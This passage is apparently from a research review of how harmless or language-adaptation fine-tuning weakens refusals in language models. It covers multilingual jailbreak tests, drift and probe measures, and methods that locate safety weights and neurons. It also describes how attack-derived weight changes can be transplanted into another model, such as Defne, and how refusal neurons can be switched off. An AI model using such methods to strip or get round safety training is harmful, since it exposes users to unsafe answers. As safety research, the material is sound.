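Hawkins and colleagues then looked for an internal measure that would account for these differences. They gave each model 44 harmful prompts, one for each SORRY-Bench topic, and 44 harmless ones, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. At a given layer, they computed:

v = mean(harmful activations) − mean(harmless activations)

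The vector v points from the model's typical internal state on a harmless prompt towards its typical state on a harmful one. Computing it before and after fine-tuning gives the drift:

Δv = v(after) − v(before)

The researchers used the layer 80% of the way through each model, where earlier measurements had shown the fine-tuned models clearly diverging from their originals. They reduced each Δv to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They measured how far a model had drifted as the distance of the resulting point from the origin, and compared that distance with the change in compliance on the English test.

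The two Llama models complied most when the drift was small and refused more requests when it was larger. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B instead refused more than before when the drift was small, and returned towards their original compliance when it was larger. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B showed no consistent relation between drift and compliance. The researchers suggest that a small drift leaves a model uncertain how to treat a request, and that the Llama models then default to complying while the two 4-billion-parameter models default to refusing.

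That explanation goes beyond the evidence, which is only correlational and covers nine fine-tuning languages in each model. No experiment changed the drift while holding everything else fixed. A model that has not been fine-tuned has zero drift and zero change in compliance, so the relation must reverse below the smallest observed drift. The effect therefore does not grow steadily with drift.

English training may also account for much of the pattern. It produced the largest drift in five of the six models, yet it often changed compliance the least. The English-trained models were also the only ones tested in the language they were trained in, and that match, rather than the size of the drift, could be what kept their behaviour stable.

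The distance also does not show which way a model moved, but a measure used by Cao and colleagues does. They fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless requests by the original model's activations, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the final token before the answer, however, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and compliance had risen more in versions where the two were closer together (rank correlation 0.87).

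The two results are compatible. Training can move a model's internal states a long way without bringing its states for harmful requests any closer to those for harmless ones, which could be why English training produced so much drift and so little change in behaviour. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim either, and they tested only English. They found that their measure could rank the fine-tuned versions of one model but could not be compared between models. This fits with Hawkins and colleagues' finding that the same amount of drift accompanied different behaviour in different models.

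### Damage in Korean, but none detected in English

Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned Cohere's Tiny Aya on 600 harmless instructions from Bactrian-X, a public multilingual collection, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They trained the model on these 1,800 examples for three epochs with LoRA, using three seeds. They registered their main predictions after seeing the result for one seed, so only the other two seeds are a fair test of those predictions.

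The researchers compared the original and fine-tuned models on 291 MultiJail prompts in each of the three languages and in Swahili, which was not in the training data. Qwen3Guard, a guard with 4 billion parameters, labelled the answers. The "guard-flagged rate" is the share of answers to harmful prompts that it called either unsafe or controversial. The guard also recorded separately whether each answer was a refusal. The changes below are averages over the three seeds:

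| Evaluation language | Flagged before | Change in points | Refused before | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 | 71.1% | −5.3 |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 | 59.8% | −10.3 |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 | 66.3% | −8.1 |
| Swahili | 6.2% | +0.3 | 50.9% | −9.3 |

The Korean rate rose from 5.2%, the lowest of the four, to 17.9%, with an increase of at least 10 points for every seed. The 95% interval for the English change runs from −1.8 to +3.8 points, which includes zero but does not rule out a small change. English refusals fell, which suggests that the training affected English too, without producing many more answers that the guard flagged as harmful. Swahili refusals fell by more than 9 points while the flagged rate stayed almost level. A model that stops refusing may still give harmless or useless replies, and the guard was least reliable in Swahili.

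The 12.7-point rise probably overstates the harm in Korean. The share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the guard flagged also rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning, so some of the 12.7 points may reflect a change in style. Subtracting the whole 5.5 points would leave a rise of 7.2 points. Native speakers who read a sample of the answers also found a smaller rise than the guard did.

Some other languages were affected about as much as Korean. On the harmful prompts from XSTest, the flagged rate rose by 10.5 points in Korean, 11.8 in Chinese and 1.8 in English, and on MultiJail several languages outside the training data showed rises close to Korean's. The gap between Korean and English appeared in both tests and in a second model family. After the same training, the guard-flagged rate of IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 rose from 19.2% to 40.3% in Korean and barely changed in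 English, though human readers disagreed about whether the Korean answers had become more harmful.

### What could explain the Korean rise?

Bad Korean training data was an obvious possible cause, since 7 of the 30 Korean examples the team spot-checked were faulty. The team therefore removed all the Korean examples and trained on 1,747 English and Chinese ones. The Korean flagged rate still reached 18.2% to 18.6% across seeds.

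Training on one language at a time separated the effects of fine-tuning language and evaluation language more clearly than the main experiment of Hawkins and colleagues did. Fine-tuning on 600 English examples alone raised the Korean rate by 8.0 points, 7.6 points more than it raised the English rate. Chinese examples alone raised the Korean rate by 11.6 points, and Korean examples alone raised it by 11.2. A developer could therefore weaken safety more in Korean than in English without using any Korean data.

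To test whether any sufficiently large change to the weights would disturb refusals, the researchers added random changes to the original model, matched in size to the real LoRA update in every part of the network. Two such updates changed the Korean flagged rate by +0.3 and −0.3 points, compared with +14.1 for the real update from the same seed. The size of the update alone therefore does not explain the effect. However, the random updates left the model's general performance intact, so this test could not show whether the real update had harmed safety by damaging the model as a whole.

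General damage is harder to rule out. After the main training, the quality of the model's answers to ordinary instructions fell from 6.32 to 5.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. Varying the amount of training did not separate the two effects. In single runs, halving the number of epochs gave the largest Korean rise (21.0 points) and the lowest quality score, while doubling it gave the smallest rise (11.3 points) and the highest score.

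The researchers also applied the finished update at reduced strength, which requires no further training. At quarter strength, the Korean rate rose by an average of 4.0 points over the three seeds, while the quality score fell by only 0.08, which could be chance. This is weak evidence of a loss of safety without a loss of ability. After subtracting the guard's change on harmless prompts, the rise was 3.2 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.9, so it might be zero.

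Nikkumbh and colleagues got a more useful comparison by training the original model to summarise news articles in one sentence, with 400 examples in each of the same three languages. Its summaries improved considerably, with their score for overlap with human-written summaries rising from 31.2 to about 39. The Korean flagged rate still rose by 4.5 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 7.2. In this experiment the guard flagged no more Korean answers to harmless prompts than before training, so a change in how it classifies harmless answers does not explain the rise.

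A developer who saw the summaries improve would have had no warning that safety had slipped. General damage to the model is still possible, because the quality of its answers to ordinary instructions fell by 0.45 points. Part of the improvement in summaries came from a change in format, as their average length fell from 150 characters to about 70, much closer to that of the human-written ones.

The smaller rise after summarisation training agrees with what Cao and colleagues found in English. They counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. Across 21 LoRA runs on seven models, refusal weakened in all 21 with Alpaca, 18 with Dolly and 15 with a collection of coding instructions. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact, though mathematics weakened it in one model. Broad collections of instructions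 appear riskier than a narrow task. Hawkins and colleagues' training data and the 1,800 examples used with Tiny Aya are both broad collections, so their results may overstate the risk for a developer training on a narrow task.

### How much depends on each language, and how much on the model?

In Tiny Aya, the evaluation language mattered more than the fine-tuning language. The same fine-tuned models showed changes from +0.3 to +12.7 points depending on the language of the test, while the rise in Korean varied only from 8.0 to 11.6 points when the training data was switched between English, Korean and Chinese. The small models Hawkins and colleagues tested were more sensitive to the fine-tuning language. Depending on that language, Qwen3-0.6B's English compliance ended between 36.5% and 72.5%, and Llama-3.2-1B's between 38.4% and 50.5%. Those figures cover only English, Portuguese and Hindi,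 and the researchers picked Portuguese and Hindi because they had produced the most extreme results in Gemma-3-1B, so typical differences between fine-tuning languages may be smaller.

The choice of model mattered more than either language. Fine-tuning on the same Hindi data raised English compliance by 47 points in Gemma-3-1B and 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, but lowered it by 47 in Qwen3-0.6B. English compliance rose steeply in the smaller Gemma and mostly fell in the larger one, so a model's family is not enough to predict the result.

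Studies disagree on whether harmless fine-tuning makes Qwen models safer. Hawkins and colleagues repeated the experiment in English and Hindi on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using the milder setting. Compliance fell again in both Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B became more compliant in English. Cao and colleagues, however, saw Qwen3-8B's compliance rise from 3.1% to between 23% and 34% after training on broad English instructions. They used prompts from other benchmarks, nearly all of which the original model refused, so its compliance had little room to fall. Whether harmless training makes a Qwen model look safer or less safe may therefore depend on how often it complied with the test prompts before training.

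Even training on refusals had effects that varied with the model. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to make three models safer by training them on OpenAI's o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. Most of the replies were refusals, but because the prompts were harmful, this was not strictly benign fine-tuning. On MultiJail, the unsafe-answer rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, though the Llama difference is small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to replies that discussed a sensitive subject carefully without plainly refusing, which made up about a third of the training data.

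Both multilingual teams recommend testing a fine-tuned model in more than one language, and Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend testing it in every language it will serve. Their results support that advice for small models. The evidence for larger models is thin. The multilingual experiments stop at 14 billion parameters and cover only English and Hindi at that size. Cao and colleagues studied models with up to 32 billion parameters, but trained and tested them only in English.

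## What happens to safety when a model is taught a new language?

Teaching a model a new language has weakened its refusals in some experiments and left them almost intact in others. Language adaptation is further training to make a model usable in a language it handles poorly or not at all. It usually takes far more data than the thousand or so harmless examples that Hawkins and colleagues used, and it changes the model more. No experiment so far has separated the effect of the new language from the effect of further training in general.

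### Why communities adapt models, and how they do it

*BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project, reports that people speak more than 7,000 languages, but fewer than 100 have enough text online to have much influence on the training of large models. In Malawi, fewer than 4% of people speak English, and everyday communication is mostly in local languages such as Chichewa. Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 scored 29% on a four-option reading test in Chichewa, barely better than guessing, and 55% after adaptation.

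Some languages have too little text to train a large model from scratch, so developers start from an existing multilingual model. They may continue its pre-training on raw text in the new language, fine-tune it on instructions and answers (often machine-translated), or do both. As in any fine-tuning, this training doesn't reinforce refusals unless the developer adds examples of them to the data.

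### A Llama model that learned Newari

In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) make the most direct claim that teaching a model a new language breaks its safety. They used Google Translate to translate a 52,000-example version of Alpaca into Newari, a language with few speakers in Nepal. They then trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model on the translated data for three epochs, using LoRA at rank 16. The paper lists the model as having 7 billion parameters, though the smallest Llama 3 that Meta released has 8 billion.

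The researchers gave the model 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench test set, in English and in Newari. They translated the Newari answers back into English, and GPT-4o labelled every answer safe, unsafe or neutral. For a second model, they used a tenth of the data to make translation pairs between English and Newari.

| Training data | Prompt language | Unsafe | Safe | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
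| Newari instructions | English | 32 | 61 | 7 |
| Newari instructions | Newari | 44 | 53 | 3 |
| Newari instructions and translation pairs | English | 44 | 55 | 1 |
| Newari instructions and translation pairs | Newari | 49 | 48 | 3 |

Upadhayay and Behzadan conclude that fine-tuning on a new language is enough to jailbreak a model, even with harmless data. But they did not train a model on the same instructions in English, and they give no safety score for the original model. Training on Alpaca in English also weakens refusals, as it did in all seven models that Cao and colleagues trained with LoRA. Some or all of the 32 unsafe English answers may therefore be due to benign fine-tuning in general rather than the new language.

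The Newari result is also hard to interpret because the original model had no working Newari refusals to lose. In preliminary tests, it did not recognise the language and could not answer in it. The 44 unsafe answers show that the model learned to answer in Newari without learning to refuse reliably, which is a real risk to users but not a loss of earlier safety.

The gap between the two languages is also uncertain. The researchers report a significant difference, but a simple calculation that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives the 12-point gap a 95% interval from about −1 to +25 points. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt could narrow that interval.

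Adding translation pairs made unsafe answers in English more common and more harmful, raising their average harmfulness score from 3.62 to 5.98. The score in Newari barely changed. Upadhayay and Behzadan suggest that training only in Newari suppresses the model's English, and that the pairs let it use its English knowledge again. If so, part of the rise comes from recovered English ability rather than a further loss of refusals.

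### Does English hold the refusals in place?

To see why some answers were safe, the researchers used the logit lens, a way of reading off which token a model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The method takes the activations h at layer ℓ and applies the model's final output step to them early:

p(next token at layer ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h at layer ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activations, W converts them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

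Upadhayay and Behzadan asked the models 51 harmful questions in Newari. For the first 100 tokens of each answer, they measured the average probability on English tokens and on Newari tokens at each of the 32 layers. Newari tokens gained probability only from about layer 25. In those late layers, English tokens kept more probability in safe answers than in unsafe ones. Upadhayay and Behzadan infer that English acts as a "safety anchor", because the model probably learned to refuse mainly in English, and that switching to Newari in the late layers bypasses that training.

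The evidence is a correlation between refusals and the probability of English tokens, and the causation could be reversed. If the model computes its refusals partly in English, refusing would itself raise that probability. No experiment raised the probability artificially to see whether refusals returned.

The comparison between the two models is also evidence against the idea that English acts as a simple anchor for safety. The model trained with translation pairs put more probability on English in both its safe and its unsafe answers, yet it gave 47 unsafe answers out of 51, compared with 36 for the model trained without them. The researchers see this as a trade-off between language ability and safety. The model trained with pairs gave only four safe answers, so the average probability it put on English in those answers is very uncertain.

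### A Turkish model that stayed safe

Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly all its refusals after the open-source community fine-tuned it on Turkish instructions. Poppi and colleagues tested the resulting model, Defne, on MultiJail and found a violation rate of 2.9% in Turkish, or about nine of the 315 prompts. The rate fell from the original model's 1.3% to 0.9% in English, and from 9.5% to 7.4% in Bengali. It did not rise by as much as one percentage point in any of the five languages for which the original model's rate was available.

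There is no starting figure for Turkish, so the Turkish rate may have risen or fallen. The Turkish prompts were machine translated, and the test was stricter about what counted as harmful because two judges had to agree. In the Newari study, one judge was told to label an answer unsafe even if it mixed harmful content with ethical advice. Llama-3.1 also probably knew much more Turkish than Llama 3 knew Newari, which would leave Defne with less to learn. Still, Defne shows that fine-tuning on another language doesn't always remove refusals, although Poppi and colleagues could break those refusals by transplanting weights from a harmfully fine-tuned model.

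### Training on raw text in five languages

Lemofouet and colleagues infer from the Newari study that adapting models to African languages may make them less robust unless developers renew the safety training. More direct evidence comes from Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They trained OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public, on 200 million tokens of raw text in each of five languages, three of them African. They measured safety before and after with a suite of English tests, on which a higher score is better. With full fine-tuning, the scores were:

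| Training language | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.1 | 82.1 |
| Nepali | 77.0 | 74.5 |
| Kyrgyz | 79.1 | 71.0 |
| Amharic | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| Hausa | 80.7 | 65.7 |
| Igbo | 81.6 | 78.2 |

Every language lowered the safety score, by between 2.9 and 16.4 points. Hausa lowered the smaller model's score relatively little but caused the larger model's biggest drop, so the size of the drop does not depend on the language alone. Each score comes from a single test run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

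The training also made the smaller model worse at following English instructions, and its accuracy on one test fell from 67.5% to 45.6%. Raw text lacks the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply, and Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that training on it can damage abilities that depend on those markers. Some models trained with other methods answered English questions in a mix of English and the new language. As in the Newari study, no model received the same amount of further training in English, so the results do not show how much of the loss comes from learning a new language.

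The loss was largely avoidable. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals it receives while the model processes 500 English instruction examples. They added up the scores in each column of a weight matrix, froze the half of the columns with the highest totals, and trained the rest. This kept the safety score, averaged over the five languages, at 85.0 for the smaller model and 80.5 for the larger one, and the models improved in the new languages about as much as they did with full fine-tuning. A variant of LoRA also preserved more safety than full fine-tuning, but the models learned much less of the new languages.

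Training on less text also reduced the drop in score. Full fine-tuning of the smaller model on a tenth of the Igbo text lowered its score to 83.5, compared with 81.6 for the full amount. In a newer model, Olmo 3 7B, the full amount of Igbo text lowered the score only from 78.6 to 77.8. But Igbo had also lowered the smaller OLMo 2's score the least, so another language might have lowered Olmo 3's score more. All these tests were in English, so they don't show whether the models would refuse a harmful request in Hausa or Igbo.

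### Merging the adapted model with the original

Zamir and colleagues adapted Gemma-3 to Chichewa and to Māori, and found that most of the safety they measured came back when they merged the result with Google's own assistant. They started from the pre-trained Gemma-3, before Google had turned it into an assistant. They continued its pre-training on a mixture of the new language and English, then fine-tuned it on instructions in both. This language expert had therefore never received Google's safety training. The merged model combines the weights of three models:

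M = G + α(A − G) + β(E − G)

Here G is the pre-trained Gemma-3, A is Google's assistant version, E is the language expert, and α and β control how much of each set of changes to add. For Chichewa, α was 0.4 and β was 0.6. Because they add up to 1, G cancels out, and M is 40% of the assistant's weights plus 60% of the expert's.

They compared the models on three English tests: BBQ for social bias, and ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts for toxic language. Higher is better on the first two tests and lower on the third. For Chichewa, the results were:

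| Size and test | Google's assistant | Expert | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BBQ | 59.34 | 48.66 | 54.25 |
| 4B, ToxiGen | 81.49 | 42.45 | 77.55 |
| 4B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.35 | 4.79 | 1.44 |
| 12B, BBQ | 67.43 | 54.37 | 70.62 |
| 12B, ToxiGen | 86.17 | 60.64 | 86.49 |
| 12B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.21 | 4.26 | 0.85 |

The merged models came close to Google's assistant or slightly exceeded it on the first two tests, but their toxicity on the third was still about four times as high. The expert lacked Google's safety training until merging added it, so the expert's poor scores do not show that learning Chichewa destroyed that training.

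The three tests measure bias and toxicity, not whether the model refuses to help with a crime, and none is in Chichewa or Māori. Zamir and colleagues write that merging is "unlikely to guarantee robust multilingual safety on its own", and they call for safety data that reflect local norms.

### Regional models in Southeast Asia

*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,954 harmful Thai prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judging the answers. The models included multilingual models and versions of them adapted to Thai or to Southeast Asia more broadly. Some adapted models were safer than the models they came from and others were less safe, with no consistent trend. The researchers suggest that the outcome depends on the training data, such as whether developers included safety examples and filtered out harmful text. One regional model, SeaLLMs-v3-7B,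 was about as safe as the commercial models.

This comparison may make some of the Thai models look safer than they are. About a fifth of the prompts come from a dataset that developers had already used in the safety training of Typhoon 2, a family of Thai models. The test included four Typhoon 2 models, which may have learned to refuse some of those prompts during training.

Recognising harm is a separate ability from refusing to help with it. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) asked models to classify prompts and responses as safe or harmful in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Gemma-SEA-LION-v4, a 27-billion-parameter regional adaptation of Gemma-3, averaged 84.2 on prompts and 75.7 on responses, compared with 83.8 and 75.0 for Gemma-3. Adaptation evidently did not damage the model's ability to recognise harm. However, Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned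 models can still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally while complying with both, so these scores are weak evidence that the model still refuses.

*IndoSafety* (2025) reports that Sailor2, another model for Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe answers to 36.7% of the prompts in one Indonesian test set, compared with 11.6% for GPT-4o. The two models are unrelated, so the gap does not show that adaptation made Sailor2 less safe. Further safety training in formal Indonesian reduced its unsafe answers in every category of risk, with only a marginal loss of ability. Its answers also became safer in Javanese and Sundanese, which suggests that the problem was more a lack of suitable safety training than an inability to refuse in those languages.

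## Why does damage in one language spread to others?

The leading explanation is that a multilingual model refuses harmful requests through much the same mechanism in every language, so training that disables refusals in English also disables them in Bengali. Researchers have found overlap between languages in models' weights, neurons and activations. They also altered the shared parts and saw refusals change, which is stronger evidence than overlap alone. The evidence that this explains the damage from fine-tuning is weaker, because only the work on weights examined models that harmful fine-tuning had made unsafe.

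### Scoring the weights that an attack changed

Fine-tuning can move billions of weights, and many of the changes may have nothing to do with refusals. Poppi and colleagues devised Safety Information Localization (SIL) to pick out the changes that do. It gives each weight a score:

SIL = |(θ_ft − θ_pre) · ∇L(x)|

Here θ_pre is the weight's original value and θ_ft its value after the attack. L(x) is the usual fine-tuning loss on a harmful prompt x with a compliant answer. The gradient ∇L is how steeply that loss would rise if this one weight increased. The researchers average the score over 16 harmful examples not used in the attack.

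The formula comes from a standard approximation. If each weight i moves by a small amount Δᵢ and has slope gᵢ, then:

L(θ_pre + Δ) ≈ L(θ_pre) + Σᵢ Δᵢgᵢ

Each term in the sum estimates how much one weight's change contributed to the change in loss, and SIL is the absolute value of that term. A weight can therefore score highly whether its change made harmful answers more or less likely. The estimate is accurate only for small changes and leaves out interactions between weights.

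Four invented weights show how the scoring works:

| Weight | Change in training | Slope of the loss | Estimated effect on the loss | SIL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | −0.02 | +6.0 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| C | +0.04 | +1.0 | +0.04 | 0.04 |
| D | 0 | −9.0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated effects add up to −0.13, so the harmful answer has become more likely. B has the highest score even though it moved only a fifth as far as A, because the loss is much more sensitive to B. D has the steepest slope but scores zero because training did not move it.

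Poppi and colleagues kept the 20% of weights with the highest scores. This gives a mask, γ, which is 1 for each selected weight and 0 for the rest. They then built a new model by "stitching" the selected weights into the original:

θ_stitched = (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre + γ ⊙ θ_ft

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The stitched model uses the attacked value wherever the mask is 1 and the original value everywhere else. If the mask selected the top quarter of the four invented weights, only B would change.

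Stitching is an intervention, so it can show that a set of changes is enough to cause harm. In both Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, stitching the top 20% of weights made the model about as unsafe in English as the full attack had. When weights were chosen only by how much they had changed, it took more of them to do the same damage. In a model this size, 20% is more than a billion weights, though the researchers call the safety information sparse.

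### Do different languages pick out the same weights?

The harmful examples used to compute the slopes can be in any language, so Poppi and colleagues could take a model attacked in English, score its weights on Italian examples, and get a mask of the changes that matter most for harmful answers in Italian. They compared masks with the Shared Information Ratio, the number of weights that appear in every mask divided by the number in one mask.

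Some overlap would occur by chance. Two random masks that each select 20% of the weights would share 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of all weights, which is 20% of either mask. Five such masks would share 0.2⁵ = 0.032% of all weights, which lowers the ratio to 0.16%.

However, finding more overlap than chance proves little here, because every mask from one attacked model uses the same weight changes, so a weight that changed a lot tends to score highly in every language. Some weights may also matter for answering any request. Poppi and colleagues therefore made a comparison mask from harmless Alpaca instructions. In Qwen-2 attacked in English, the English mask shared 90.5% of its weights with the Italian mask, 71.4% with the Chinese, 67.7% with the Bengali and 61.5% with the Arabic, but only 36.2% with the harmless mask.

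The overlap across five languages at once was less consistent:

| Model and language of the attack | Shared by all five languages | Shared by the harmful and harmless masks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, English | 45.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-2, Italian | 44.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen-2, Chinese | 40.7% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.1, English | 97.9% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1, French | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1, Hindi | 57.0% | 50.8% |

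The gap is very wide for Llama attacked in English and only about 4 points for Qwen-2 attacked in Chinese. But the two columns are not directly comparable, because one counts weights shared by five masks and the other counts weights shared by only two. Five masks are less likely to agree than two, so the small gaps understate the sharing. A fairer comparison would use five harmless masks, one per language. Without it, we cannot tell whether languages share the weights behind harmful answers more than those behind ordinary ones.

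The paper also describes the harmless mask in two ways. According to one passage, the researchers only replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, which would leave the weight changes the same. Another passage refers to the overlap after harmful and benign fine-tuning, which could mean that the harmless mask came from a separately trained model. In that case, it would not share the weight changes that the harmful masks have in common, and that alone would widen the gap.

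Llama's high figure depends more on the English attack than on where the original model stores safety information. The English and French masks shared 98.9% of their weights after the English attack but 67.4% after the French one. SIL computes the slopes from the original model, so for the same examples they are identical in both cases and only the weight changes differ. Poppi and colleagues suggest this is because Llama's internal concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. That may be right, but the effect would have to come through how English training changes the weights.

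To test whether the shared weights spread the damage, the researchers stitched only the weights common to the English and Italian masks into the original Qwen-2. Its English violation rate rose about as high as under the full attack, while their harmless comparison stayed safe. Stitching only the weights common to all five languages also made the model much less safe in each language, though the full attack did more damage. Those weights make up 45.8% of a mask that covers 20% of the model's weights, or about 9% of all its weights.

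### Freezing the shared weights

Freezing these shared weights may not stop an attack, because fine-tuning may be able to change other weights to the same effect. Boyi Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that freezing safety-critical weights did not prevent fine-tuning attacks, and suggested that training had used such "alternative pathways".

Poppi and colleagues tested this idea by freezing the shared weights, repeating the attack and running SIL again. They then stitched the newly identified shared weights into the original model. For Qwen-2 attacked in English, the violation rates were:

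| Evaluation language | Original | Full attack, nothing frozen | Shared weights stitched | New shared weights stitched, after freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | 31.7% | 30.5% |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 20.0% | 16.2% |
| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 23.8% | 17.5% |

The researchers think they have found an alternative pathway, and the violation rate supports this. Stitching an entirely different set of weights made the model unsafe in 30.5% of English cases, almost the same as the 31.7% from the original set. The researchers also cite the lack of overlap between the new weights and the frozen ones, but SIL makes this inevitable. A frozen weight does not change, so it scores zero, like weight D in the example, and cannot rank near the top.

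The new shared set was probably about twice as large as the first, which held about 9% of the weights. The unchanged settings imply that each of the five new masks again held 20% of the weights, and the masks overlapped by 99.9%, so the shared set would also hold about 20%. The alternative pathway may therefore need more weights to do the same damage. The comparison also omits the full model's violation rate after the second attack, so it does not show whether, or by how much, freezing weakened the attack.

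The experiment still rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which refusals depend on one shared set of weights and an attack has to change those weights to remove them. Changing the shared weights is enough to remove many refusals, but an attack can also work by changing other weights. Any change that makes harmful answers more likely lowers the training loss, and there seem to be several ways to make such a change in a large model.

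### Transplanting the damage into a Turkish model

The shared changes also increased violations in Defne, a version of Llama-3.1 further trained in Turkish. Poppi and colleagues copied the shared weights from the attacked Llama-3.1 into Defne, which had kept nearly all its refusals. The violation rate rose from 2.9% to 19.4% in Turkish (from about 9 of the 315 prompts to about 61), from 0.9% to 25.7% in English, and from 1.3% to 11.7% in Italian, where the effect was smallest.

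The researchers had not used Turkish to find the shared weights, so the effect extends beyond the languages they did use. Changes learned on the original Llama still worked after the Turkish training, which suggests that this training left the relevant parts of the network in roughly their old roles. An attacker who already had those changes could reuse them without further training.

Any transplant overwrites part of what Defne learned from its Turkish data, which might disturb its refusals even if the transplanted values were harmless. Copying the same weights from the original, safe Llama-3.1 into Defne would be a useful control. Still, the consistent rise in six languages makes the harmful values the more likely cause.

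### Switching off shared neurons

A neuron is a larger unit than a weight, usually one entry in a list of numbers computed by part of a layer. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Two related papers from 2026, which share two authors, looked for safety neurons in different parts.

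Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, studied attention neurons in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured a neuron's importance by switching it off and seeing how far the model's output moved:

importance(N, x) = ‖output(x) − output without N(x)‖

They averaged this over 802 harmful prompts and, separately, 1,000 ordinary ones. In each layer, they took the top 3% of neurons on harmful prompts and discarded those that were also in the top 3% on ordinary prompts. The two groups overlapped by more than 90%, so less than 0.3% of each layer's neurons remained. They did this for each language and defined a language's shared safety neurons as the remaining neurons it has in common with English.

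In later work, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, turned to feed-forward neurons and dropped the special role of English. They gave the model matching safe and unsafe prompts in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. For each neuron they calculated Δ, its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average on safe ones, and ρ, its typical variation within each group. The score is:

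SCAR = z(Δ/ρ) + z(Δ)

The function z puts each quantity on a common scale within its part of the network. The first term is high when a neuron reliably separates unsafe from safe prompts, and the second is high when the difference is large. The researchers kept the top 5,000 neurons for each language. They call the neurons that appeared on all six lists the safety kernel, which made up 0.12% of the neurons examined in Qwen3 and 0.15% in Llama.

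That much agreement could not arise by chance from lists so short. But the six sets of prompts are versions of the same requests, so some neurons may appear on every list because they respond to a topic such as weapons, without taking part in refusals. Agreement between the lists cannot settle this, which is why both teams also switched the neurons off and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o judged the model to have fulfilled. The changes on MultiJail, in percentage points, were:

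| Neurons switched off | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: the language's own safety neurons | +32.6 | +36.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues: those shared with English | +11.9 | +5.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues: as many random neurons as shared ones | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Xie and colleagues: the language's own safety neurons | +60.4 | +49.9 |
| Xie and colleagues: those shared by all six languages | +52.7 | +45.1 |
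| Xie and colleagues: as many random neurons as shared ones | +1.2 | −2.3 |

In both studies, switching off the shared neurons did more harm than switching off random ones, so the shared neurons do affect refusals. The studies disagree about how much refusals depend on them. Zhang and colleagues found that switching off the shared neurons caused only about a sixth to a third of the loss of safety caused by switching off all of a language's safety neurons, yet they describe the two losses as comparable. The averages behind this comparison cover slightly different languages, and switching off fewer neurons should have a smaller effect, but the gap is too wide to call the losses comparable.

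The safety kernel, by contrast, reproduced about 90% of the effect of the full lists. Suppressing it raised the attack success rate from 16.4% to 69.1% in Qwen3 and from 26.5% to 71.6% in Llama. The kernel did not depend heavily on any one language. Leaving out one of the six languages enlarged it by 8.3% on average, with a maximum of 17.6% for Bengali. The results may differ because the neurons came from different parts of the network or were chosen in different ways.

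The random controls may have been too weak. Xie and colleagues matched the random neurons to the kernel in number and location, but not in how active they were. The second term of their score favours neurons whose activation shifts a lot, and setting such a neuron to zero is likely to disturb the model more than zeroing a typical one. A stricter test would zero equally active neurons that do not distinguish safe from unsafe prompts.

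They also did the opposite, strengthening the kernel's activity. They recorded its average activations while the model refused requests in English and Chinese, multiplied them by four, and added them to the same neurons while the model responded to harmful requests in other languages. Attack success fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen3, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma-2-9B. The effect was much smaller than that of suppression, but it is harder to explain as damage to the model, because activations recorded in two languages made responses safer in others.

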